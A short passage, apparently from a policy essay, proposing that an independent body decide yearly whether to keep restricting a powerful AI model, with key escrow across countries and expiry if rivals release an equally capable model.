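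The full version would still give its holder some power, so an independent body should decide each year whether to renew the restriction, and key-holders in several countries should keep a copy in escrow. The body should give particular weight to whether other developers are also withholding such models, because an agreement among them could delay the danger for years. If someone publishes an equally capable model, the body should let the restriction expire, because it will be keeping the skill from almost no one except honest laboratories.
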